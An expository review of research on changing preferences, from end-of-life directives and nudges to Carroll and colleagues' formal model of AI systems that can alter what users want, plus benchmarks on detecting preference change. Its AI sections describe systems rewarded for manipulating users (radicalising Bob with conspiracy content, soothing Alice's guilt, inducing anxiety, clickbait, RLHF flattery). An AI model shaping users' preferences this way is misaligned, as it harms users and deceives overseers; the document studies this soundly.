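Individual studies suggest that preferences are more stable. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, asked 104 patients whether they preferred life-prolonging care or comfort care. After one month, 81 percent gave the same answer. During follow-up of up to three months, 32 percent changed their answer at least once, in no consistent direction. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61 percent gave consistent ratings of how important it was to extend their lives,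 compared with 86 percent for being comfortable.

Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, in *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, compared older Americans' answers in 2012 and 2018 about whether they would want life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. Individuals gave the same answer 86 percent of the time for disability and 76 percent of the time for pain. But only about 16 percent wanted treatment if disabled and 27 percent if in pain, so random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 73 and 61 percent of the time.

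These figures show that a signed refusal is useful evidence of what someone wanted just before losing capacity, but that an old one may be out of date. They provide little evidence about the oldest patients, and a review of 40 studies, *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025), found a lack of research on people over 80. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on recorded wishes. That suits many people with cancer, but a patient with advanced dementia may no longer be able to take part.

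### Nudges and approval after the fact

A nudge changes how people see a choice without taking away any options. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017), Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. He accepts that such a nudge is paternalistic, but only about the means people use to reach their ends.

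The test works well when people already want what the nudge brings about. In one of Sunstein's examples, Edna wants to join her university's pension plan but never gets round to it, and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. In another, Ted wants to stop smoking and does so after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70 percent agreed that they had some problem with self-control, so cases like Ted's may be common.

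Sunstein also describes Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan and likes it, but would have liked an expensive plan just as much had she started with it. Because she would approve of either nudge, her approval can't show which is better. Sunstein concedes that someone then has to ask directly which plan would do more for her welfare. The test still rules out any plan she would dislike. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects more broadly that Thaler and Sunstein judge choices by the preferences people would have without errors in their thinking, but behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options.

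L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised the further problem that a nudge can create the values by which people later approve of it. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they conclude that the test gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of someone who prefers a childless life until the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, although it seems illegitimate.

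Asking him beforehand as well would block this nudge, but not every bad one. Pettigrew imagines another person with these utilities:

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Now, and later if childless | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if a parent | 8 | 12 |

This person always prefers being a parent to being childless. But becoming a parent would make him value both lives far less, so nudging him into it seems like a bad idea.

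As a repair, Pettigrew proposes asking both before and after, but basing each answer on a weighted average of the person's utilities at different times. If his present self gets three times the weight of his later one, parenthood scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 and childlessness scores 120, so the nudge fails.

The repaired test gives a more surprising result for the man who is happy to have adopted. Before adopting, he values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and childlessness 12, so Pettigrew accepts the nudge that seemed illegitimate at first. The test would reject the nudge only if the man's present self had at least about 97 percent of the weight. The result depends mostly on the 128, which is hard to check, and a government that wants more adoptions has a motive to overestimate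 it.

Pettigrew adds safeguards. The government has to use the weights the person gives his selves, and if he says he wouldn't recognise himself as a parent, his later self probably gets little weight. If he hasn't settled on any weights, the government needs strong evidence that he would choose ones that favour the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' aims, which Pettigrew compares to party propaganda in schools. The government should also nearly always respect the person's own view of what is rational. If an employee knows the arguments and still cares little about her retired self, her government should not nudge her to raise her pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. Pettigrew admits that the knowledge these conditions require is hard to get, so in practice they would permit few nudges into life-changing choices.

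Changing preferences also make it harder to say when someone is autonomous. Many philosophers hold that a preference is truly someone's own if she would endorse it on reflection, but in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* Pettigrew asks when she has to endorse it. If endorsing it while she has it is enough, then a parent whom the government secretly manipulated into adopting a child is autonomous. If she has to endorse it beforehand, then many people who willingly became parents are not autonomous. It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. A gambler who asks a casino to stop him playing after an hour takes an option away from his later self, but he may also be directing his life as a whole. Pettigrew leaves these questions open.

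### Which choice was the mistake?

Economists have traditionally avoided such questions by assuming that people choose what is best for them. This assumption doesn't work if someone orders fruit after lunch but takes crisps when she is hungry. Kőszegi and Rabin argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that choices alone can never reveal what makes her better off, however many we observe.

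In the most extreme example, someone always chooses cake over a painful early death. She might still be best off if that death were her only option, because well-being can depend on which options a person has as well as on what she gets. We can't use her choices to refute this, since she takes the cake whenever she has a choice, so we reject it on the basis of common sense.

A more ordinary example is someone who would be happier without sweets in the house but never gets rid of them. She may know this but hate to admit that she is too weak to resist them, or she may wrongly expect to resist them. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but she is making a mistake only in the second.

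Kőszegi and Rabin think choices can reveal mistakes if we add a reasonable assumption. Suppose a woman bets on a coin, and we assume she values money equally whichever way it lands. After three heads in a row, she accepts lower stakes to win more on tails, which she doesn't do when there have been no earlier flips. She evidently believes tails is due. After three heads, she also prefers a bet that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples, so she must like oranges more. The bet she chose is still worse for her, because it pays less fruit and is no more likely to pay oranges.

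The same method works for changing tastes, but it requires more assumptions. In the buprenorphine study, people valued a future dose more if they were craving the drug when they chose. If we assume that the craving doesn't affect what the dose will be worth to them later, some of these valuations must be wrong. To decide which ones, we also have to assume something about when people predict well, for example that they do so when their present state matches their later one.

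Economists have proposed several standards for judging the welfare of people whose choices conflict. The most cautious comes from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who define welfare by what a person chooses, not by her well-being. For them, one option is better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. If she always picks either fruit or crisps over stale bread, but her choice between fruit and crisps depends on her hunger, then both are better than bread and neither is better than the other. An adviser who follows this rule won't side with one self against another, but gets no answer when the selves disagree.

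Economists can get more answers by setting aside choices that people made under a misunderstanding. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim also uses reports of well-being to work out what people would choose if correctly informed. But someone still has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding.

Another standard is the view of a "long-run self", who gives no extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. By this standard, the gym member should go to the long exercise class, even though on the day she would rather stay at home. In *The Apple Tree*, Anwar criticises both this approach, which ignores the self who is deciding, and the approach based only on that self's preferences.

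The deciding self isn't obviously wrong. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, DesRoches discusses Joe, who chooses cake in a cafeteria and regrets it in front of a mirror. Gerardo Infante and colleagues point out that Joe may value small pleasures as well as health, and that what he cares about most depends on what he is looking at. DesRoches replies that health should count for more if Joe has a stable commitment to it that he endorses on reflection. That is a good reason to discount a passing temptation, but it doesn't settle the finance student's case, because she could have a stable commitment to teaching now and to making money in ten years.

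Under the remaining standard, the adviser corrects for a known error. If the person shows projection bias, the adviser uses the utilities that person will actually have, so the traveller should book the lake. This standard gives a definite answer without favouring prudence over pleasure, but the adviser needs evidence that this person is making the error. Someone who already allows fully for the heat needs no correction, and the students who chose too much variety in their snacks would need the opposite correction.

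### Correcting a forecast or overriding a value

An adviser can correct someone's forecast to help her get what she already wants, but overriding her values replaces what she wants with something else. Sunstein (2019), in *Back to Mill?*, similarly distinguishes choices that go wrong because of missing information or bias from disagreements about what a good life is.

When a travel agent reminds the traveller in January how hot July will be, he corrects her forecast, and she books the trip to the lake herself. If he booked it without asking, he would be overstepping, but he would still be serving her present wish to enjoy her holiday.

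Suppose instead that the finance student's parents could commit her to a banking career and were sure she would be glad of it in ten years. They may be right, but she has already predicted this, and that prediction is why she wants to stay out of banking. They have no fact that would change her mind, so they would be overriding her values if they committed her.

A healthy woman who wants to sign a directive refusing dialysis falls between these cases. Healthy people tend to expect life on dialysis to be worse than patients say it is, and her doctor can show her the evidence. She may change her mind if she was refusing only because she expected to be miserable, but the evidence gives her no reason to reconsider if she can't bear the thought of depending on a machine, however content she might become. Many people probably have both reasons and couldn't say how much each one matters.

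When a patient writes a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she develops dementia, her doctor can ask, while she can still answer, whether she would refuse even if she knew she would be content. If she later develops dementia and seems happy, a doctor who follows the directive may let her die because she wrongly predicted she would be unhappy, and one who ignores it may override a value she had thought about carefully. If the directive records her answer, that doctor will at least know whether she had considered that she might be happy.

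## A formal model of an AI adviser whose user's preferences change

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. Like the Russian nobleman's wife, the assistant has instructions from a person's earlier self and her later one, and it can't follow both.

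Carroll and colleagues complicate this case by supposing that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps urging them to eat well. It therefore supports Alice's fast-food habit until she no longer feels guilty, and she ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who gave the original instructions would be horrified. Unlike the nobleman's wife, who would have had no part in the fading of his ideals, the assistant caused the change in Alice, and its training rewarded it for doing so.

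Carroll and colleagues extended the standard mathematical model of decision-making in AI so that the system's actions can change what the user wants. They compared eight ways of scoring such a system and found serious faults in all of them.

### Letting the user's preferences change

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that makes one decision after another. It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. For a delivery robot, the states might be its possible locations, and the reward might be a point for each parcel it delivers. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

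This model has only one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a set of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could come to be in, and label each one θ. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the transition function gives the probability that action a will lead to state s′ and reward function θ′ if the world is now in state s and the person has reward function θ. If the assistant reassures Alice, for example, the outside world may stay the same while her θ changes.

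Each reward function can score any step, including steps at which the person has a different one. Alice can judge today how bad it would be to live on burgers next year, even if she expects to be happy with them by then. To calculate a total score, someone therefore has to choose a θ for every step:

R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H)

The model leaves this choice open, and each way of making it is a different answer to the question of whose preferences count.

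Sometimes the choice makes no difference to which policy is best. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Alice's case is ambiguous because one of her reward functions favours refusing the burger and the other favours ordering it.

A person's θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because developers learn reward functions from what people do or say, and current methods can't reliably distinguish changes in preferences from changes in beliefs.

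### Two test cases and eight objectives

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary outlook. Bob with his ordinary outlook scores each showing at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist scores each at +100. Each version of Bob gives the same score to every showing, whichever outlook Bob would have at the time. The case is ambiguous because the first reward function makes it best never to show him the theories, while the second makes it best always to show them.

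The second example adapts a case from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate it.

The table lists the eight objectives and the best policy under each. Bob starts out uninfluenced, and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Bob | Derek |
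|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Show him the theories | Leave him alone |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Show him the theories | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Myopic | Those he has at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
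| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that step, which the system may not change | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

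Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy for it makes the person's reward functions develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes changes that are only a side effect of pursuing something else.

### Scoring each moment by the preferences of that moment

The real-time objective can favor changing the user's preferences, even though it seems fair because the self who lives through each moment judges it. With Bob, the first showing scores −100 because he is still uninfluenced, and each later one scores 100. The total is 0 over two steps and 100 over three. Doing nothing for three steps would score less than 100, so the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, the total is 800.

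Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) come close to this objective. Their reward is usually a click or another sign of engagement, and each click reflects what the user likes at the time. To get more clicks over a long period, the system has to learn how its recommendations change what users click on later.

Adding up the scores can show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if uninfluenced Bob and influenced Bob score on the same scale. Someone defending that conclusion might reply that if the change were so bad, uninfluenced Bob would have scored it low enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and that this contest would never end.

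A stronger objection comes from an example where the two selves agree. A person's first reward function gives 5 for each step at which the system does nothing and 0 for each step at which it influences her. Her second gives 25 and 20. Under both functions, it is best for the system never to influence her. But under real-time scoring, doing nothing for three steps earns 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 from the first function, then 20 and 25 from the second, for a total of 45. This makes the best policy under real-time scoring one that both selves reject.

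The second function is the first with 20 added, so the two selves have the same preferences. If the extra 20 measured real happiness, someone might still want the system to produce it. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the wish that both selves share.

### Scoring by the first preferences or the last

Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences would stop the system from gaining reward from new preferences, as it can under the real-time objective. This protects Bob if he starts out uninfluenced. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his reward function, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him the theories. Even if he later returned to his ordinary outlook by chance and wanted them to stop, the system would influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically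 might not help, because by then the system would have kept him asking for more conspiracy theories.

Lock-in can also prevent someone from discovering a new taste. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot working together in a cooking video game, where each soup needs three onions and one plate. The player grows to like whichever item she has been carrying. Suppose she starts out caring only about plates, wanders to the far side of the kitchen and is about to bring back an onion. A robot scored by her initial preferences has a reason to block her way, because if she came to like onions, she would carry fewer plates. A robot scored by her preferences at each moment instead blocks the plates until she takes up onions, because a player who loves onions gets three small rewards per soup, while one who loves plates gets only one.

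A system scored by a user's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them, as Derek's case shows. His initial self gives poetry a high score, so the best policy is to push him into it and keep him there. As a poet, he scores his life at −10 a step, but the system's objective doesn't count that score. The longer he remains a poet, the worse the result is for his later self, and Carroll and colleagues point out that examples of this kind can be made arbitrarily bad by real-time standards.

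The case for serving final preferences is stronger if people's judgement improves with experience. But serving them also gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier selves' objections don't count. With Bob, a single showing is enough to make influence worthwhile, since the conspiracy theorist it creates approves of the step that created him. With Derek, the best policy is to push him into poetry but let him stop at the last step, so that his ambition returns and he looks back on the poetry with approval.

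This is a mechanical version of the "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning that Harman criticised. It also resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which developers train a chatbot to give answers that human raters prefer. The raters judge each answer after reading it, so flattering them or hiding information from them may raise the score. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) reported that in similar experiments, training a model to earn users' approval led to manipulative behaviour in rare cases.

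### How far ahead the system looks

The myopic objective sets the horizon to a single step, so the system can't plan to gain from a change in someone's preferences. This protects Bob if he hasn't been influenced, because only the immediate loss of 100 counts. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the objective still favours showing him more conspiracy content. It also favours pushing Derek into poetry, because he wants to be a poet at the moment of the push.

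Carroll and colleagues found that earlier researchers disagreed about whether shorter horizons reduce influence, and they explain why each side was partly right. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps. It can also remove the incentive for influence whose losses come before its gains, as in Bob's case. But it can encourage other kinds of influence by leaving out harm that comes later. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less afterwards, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it. A system that plans further ahead will offer proper news except at the last step, when there are no later clicks to lose.

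They prove a general result about the second effect. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, the outcome of every action is certain, and she can't return to her old reward function once the system has influenced her. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after influencing her than it ever could without doing so, and the horizon is long enough, then every optimal policy under real-time scoring will influence her. The proof works because the system loses reward only once by influencing her but gains from it at every later step. If influencing her loses 1,000 units of reward and then adds 1 per step, the system comes out ahead after a little over 1,000 steps. Bob can go back to his old outlook, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same arithmetic applies.

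No horizon is safe in general. In one example, influencing the user is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, leaving the user alone gives a reward just above 0 on the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0, while influencing her gives 1 on every step, so influence is optimal only for odd horizons. Real systems are unlikely to behave so oddly, but they can influence people in several ways at once, and lengthening the horizon to eliminate clickbait may give a system time to learn how to make users addicted.

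It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a video site chooses each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. The system chooses one video at a time, but its prediction includes the effects of that choice on the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session.

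### Objectives designed to limit influence

The natural shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system. This avoids locking people into their first preferences, because it allows for the ways they would have changed anyway. But it gives the system no credit for helping someone change for the better in a way they would not have managed alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. It also gives the wrong result for Derek, who would have stayed ambitious without the system. The objective therefore scores every step by his ambition, and the system pushes him into poetry.

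The constrained real-time objective forbids such changes. The system maximizes its real-time score, but only in ways that let the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This leaves Bob's and Derek's preferences alone, but almost anything a useful assistant does will change its user a little. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy that met the condition was to do nothing.

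Another approach is to choose one set of preferences as the right one and score everything by it. The set might be what the person would want without her known biases. Or it might be what she would want if she knew more and thought faster, an ideal that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. If the choice is right, the objective has no further problem, but someone has to make that choice. The person may also lose the chosen preferences over time, as Derek would lose his ambition if the adviser served it.

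The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing between a person's selves by requiring them to agree. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From these policies, the system must pick one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues see this objective as a more general form of Pettigrew's first proposal about nudges, which was to ask people both before and after the nudge.

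This objective permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to become either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which would be better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck would be worst. The system may therefore persuade Taylor either way, but it may not do nothing. Such agreement is rare. Uninfluenced Bob objects to any showing and unhappy Derek objects to any push, so in both cases the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

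The test also protects users less than it appears to, as another example shows. Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than his target. His target is two, so he drinks one and scores his situation at −1. The system can raise his target, but only by making him anxious about dehydration. If it raises the target to three, he will drink two. His original self scores this at 0, but his anxious new self scores it at −5.

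Carroll and colleagues list making Charlie anxious as the best policy under their objective, though they find it hard to say whether this is acceptable. The policy meets the requirement because each of Charlie's selves compares the two outcomes while keeping its own level of anxiety fixed. They all like the extra water, and none counts the anxiety that the change would add. The requirement therefore ensures that no self would have preferred the system to do nothing, but Charlie can still end up feeling worse. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of the model: a reward function can't directly score the change from one reward function to another, so Alice's can penalize eating burgers but not her becoming someone who no longer minds eating them.

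### What the mathematics can't settle

Carroll and colleagues prove the theorem about long horizons and calculate which policy each objective favours in each example. One example is enough to show that an objective sometimes gives a particular result. Whether that result is bad is a matter of judgement, and they say that readers may disagree with their verdicts. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but they do not prove that every possible objective must fail.

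The eight objectives also leave out some possibilities, such as Pettigrew's weighted average. Carroll and colleagues discuss it but don't test it separately, because they count any fixed mixture of reward functions as a kind of privileged objective. It can be tested on another of their examples, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. If her tired self has weight w, a nudge scores 100 − 200w and leaving her alone scores 110w − 100. The trainer should therefore nudge her unless her tired self has more than about 65 percent of the weight.

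That seems a reasonable answer, but Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No fixed weight can produce both results, nor can any other rule based only on the numbers. Some people won't feel this conflict, because they think Diana has a right to be left alone too. One could also say that the model omits whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers can't include everything relevant in a system that deals with people's hobbies, politics and friendships all at once.

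Treating the user's preferences as part of the state of the world doesn't remove the need to choose which preferences to evaluate by. It allows the problem to be written as an ordinary Markov decision process, with one reward function that takes account of what the user currently wants. But this function still has to score the step at which the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If it uses the preferences he has at that step, it is the same as the real-time objective and has the same faults. If it uses some other preferences, someone still has to choose them.

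Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective in their model can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process by storing the whole history in the state and awarding the total score at the end. A single reward function can therefore represent any answer to the question of whose preferences count, so using one doesn't rule any of them out.

In some ways the model makes the problem easier than it is. It assumes that developers know every reward function a person could have and how the system's actions would change which one they have. It also assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which is doubtful for a recommender that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues argue that these assumptions strengthen their conclusion, because the disagreement between selves remains even when nothing is uncertain. They are right about the disagreement, but their argument is weaker as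 a guide to practice, where learning the missing facts might show which self is mistaken.

### Extensions and alternatives

*Constructive Alignment*, which extends the model most directly, does use some of those facts. It separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and distinguishes the actions a system chooses from the way its designers present them. The system then tries to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

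1. It must not create too much conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments.
2. She must not reject the outcome when she looks back on it.
3. It must not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
4. It must not add to the factual errors behind her preferences.
5. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The fourth limit can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob adds to his errors, while nudging Diana to exercise doesn't mislead her. The second limit wouldn't protect Bob, because it relies on his final preferences, and as a conspiracy theorist he would approve of how he had been changed. Neither limit helps much with Alice if she knows exactly what fast food does to her and no longer cares.

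The third limit caps the distance between the person's expected preferences and those she would have had under some baseline policy, both at any one step and summed over all steps. The per-step cap is meant to slow change, but as written it would allow the whole permitted shift at once. The sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If a reading tutor moves a child's tastes by 0.1 and the effect lasts, it adds 0.1 to the sum at each step, or 10 after a hundred steps. The limit could therefore rule out a lasting benefit while allowing a brief manipulation.

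*Constructive Alignment* criticises the requirement of unambiguous desirability for favouring inaction. This criticism is fair for most of the examples, but not for Taylor's. The paper's own five limits depend on choices it leaves open, including the baseline against which a person's development is compared. Using how she would have developed without the system as the baseline makes sense for preventing manipulation, but less sense if she would otherwise have stayed addicted to a drug. The paper accepts that the limits rest on value judgements and aims to make them explicit.

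*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how developers should treat data in which a person's moral judgements differ from one occasion to the next. They should follow a change if it is legitimate and may want to ignore it if it is not. They should also allow for random variation in the person's answers. To tell these cases apart, they need to know what caused the difference, which the answers alone may not reveal.

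Lock-in can happen even if nothing in a system's objective rewards influence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a whole population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and updates it at rate λ. Because people rely on an assistant that suits them, it pulls their values towards its estimate with strength α. Meanwhile, experience pulls their values with strength w towards E, the values that best fit current conditions:

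M(next) = M + λ(V − M)

V(next) = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The full model also includes chance and the influence of neighbours. Without them, if conditions change steadily by v at each step, the user's values end up trailing E by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). If v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, the gap is 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant for which α and λ are both 0.1 doubles the gap to 0.2, because it keeps pulling the user back towards an out-of-date picture of her. She may not notice, since in the model her trust depends on how well the assistant agrees with her, not on whether they both keep up with changing conditions.

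Tomašev and colleagues conclude from their analysis and simulations that a fixed strength of alignment can leave people and groups stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances, and that a more adaptive approach may reduce this risk. Their model assumes that some values fit the times best and that moving towards them is useful. They acknowledge that someone could be right to resist the times, but the model can't show when.

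*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues, more radically, that an AI system should not aim to satisfy people's preferences at all, because those preferences change and conflict. Instead, it should follow standards that suit its role, much as a doctor or a lawyer does, and the people it affects should agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

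This would rule out some of the worst policies in the examples, since hardly anyone would agree to an assistant that makes people anxious so that they drink more water. Its implications for Alice's fast food are less clear. A good assistant might remind her of her earlier instructions and then place the order, or it might refuse, as she asked it to. People who agree that the assistant should be honest and helpful could still disagree about which is right.

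## How AI assistants and recommender systems handle changing preferences

Alice told her assistant that she had changed her mind about fast food, but many users don't mention such changes. A new father may keep asking for holiday ideas without explaining that he no longer wants nightlife. To serve him well, an assistant has to detect that his preferences have changed, predict what he wants now and decide whether to follow the change. It can do one of these well and another badly. For example, Alice's assistant could detect at once that she no longer feels guilty about burgers and still be wrong to order one.

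### Noticing a change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models notice when a user's preferences change. Real conversations don't record when or why preferences change, so researchers can't use them to check a model's answers. Li and colleagues instead had a program decide how each imaginary user's preferences would change over six months, and AI models then wrote conversations to match. Some life events, such as a new job, changed two to five related preferences. The user mentioned the event but did not state her new preferences, although her later conversations might reflect them.

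One imaginary user runs a restaurant. In September, after a break-up, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model has to pick the best of five replies. The correct one lists three things to do tomorrow. Another, a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, fits the preference she had in September.

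The test has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, and the preference had changed in 59 percent of the questions. Each history is about as long as a 400-page book. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, answering 52.8 percent correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent that random guessing would give.

Those ten could do worse than chance because the researchers kept only the questions that five AI models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history, so the correct reply is usually one that a model would not expect. The overall scores therefore probably understate how well assistants do in ordinary use, and comparisons within the test are more informative.

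All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but the average difference was small, at 25.1 percent correct compared with 27.9 percent. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 percent of the time on average, compared with the 25 percent expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. So models do keep using outdated preferences, but this explains only a small part of their errors, most of which fitted neither the old preference nor the new one.

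The researchers also gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences and varied how much of the history the models saw.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main problem. The models often failed to work out what the evidence implied, even though they had it. People found this easier, although someone had already pointed them to the right event and preference. When three annotators saw the old preference and the user's account of the event, at least two of them picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. Even with a sentence stating the change, GPT-6 Astra was wrong about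 half the time, so it has other difficulties besides noticing changes.

Assistants often handle long histories by searching for relevant passages or keeping notes. A search for passages about confidence or debates is unlikely to find the fire at the restaurant. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 percent to between 40 and 43 percent when it saw only ten passages, whether these were chosen by a search method or were the most recent. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also did worse when they answered from their own notes, even though they were instructed to write down any changed preference.

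### Predicting what the user wants now

An assistant could also make the opposite mistake of treating every promotion or illness as a sign of new preferences. To find out how often events change what people want, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants described something new they planned to do and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later they rated them again.

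The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened after 17.5 percent of the 470 events they analysed, so an assistant that assumed a large change after every event would usually be wrong. If the threshold is lowered to one point, the share of events that count rises to 69.6 percent.

Even the lower figure may be too high, because ratings also change when people answer carelessly or are in a different mood. The main estimate leaves out plans that fell through, which would have been a useful comparison. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training.

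The models in the test could not ask the user anything, but a real assistant could ask the restaurant owner whether she would still like a story. Her answer would give it much the same information as the added sentence that made both newer models more accurate.

Asking users works less well for preferences they do not have yet, because they may mispredict them. Participants in the 13-week study also predicted their later ratings. If they had projection bias, their predictions should have changed less over time than their ratings did. Li and colleagues point out that the data allow a direct test of this.

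### Change or noise

Someone may give different answers on different days without having changed her mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* examines this with 404 people who decided which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The patients differed in eight ways, such as how many children they had, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session.

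On average, participants' answers to a repeated pair differed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They differed least often when nearly everything favoured one patient. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much each feature mattered to that person. The fitted models tended to agree less the further apart two sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

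The researchers then trained AI systems to predict people's choices. They compared participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable with those whose answers and models were both relatively unstable. Systems trained on one person's choices alone had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points.

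Some of this difference is unavoidable. If someone gives an unusual answer one time in five, a system that knows her usual answers perfectly will still be wrong one time in five. The way the errors developed is better evidence of real change. For three of the four sessions used for training, systems trained on that one session became less accurate as participants in the unstable group answered more questions. Steady carelessness would not cause that decline, though growing tiredness might.

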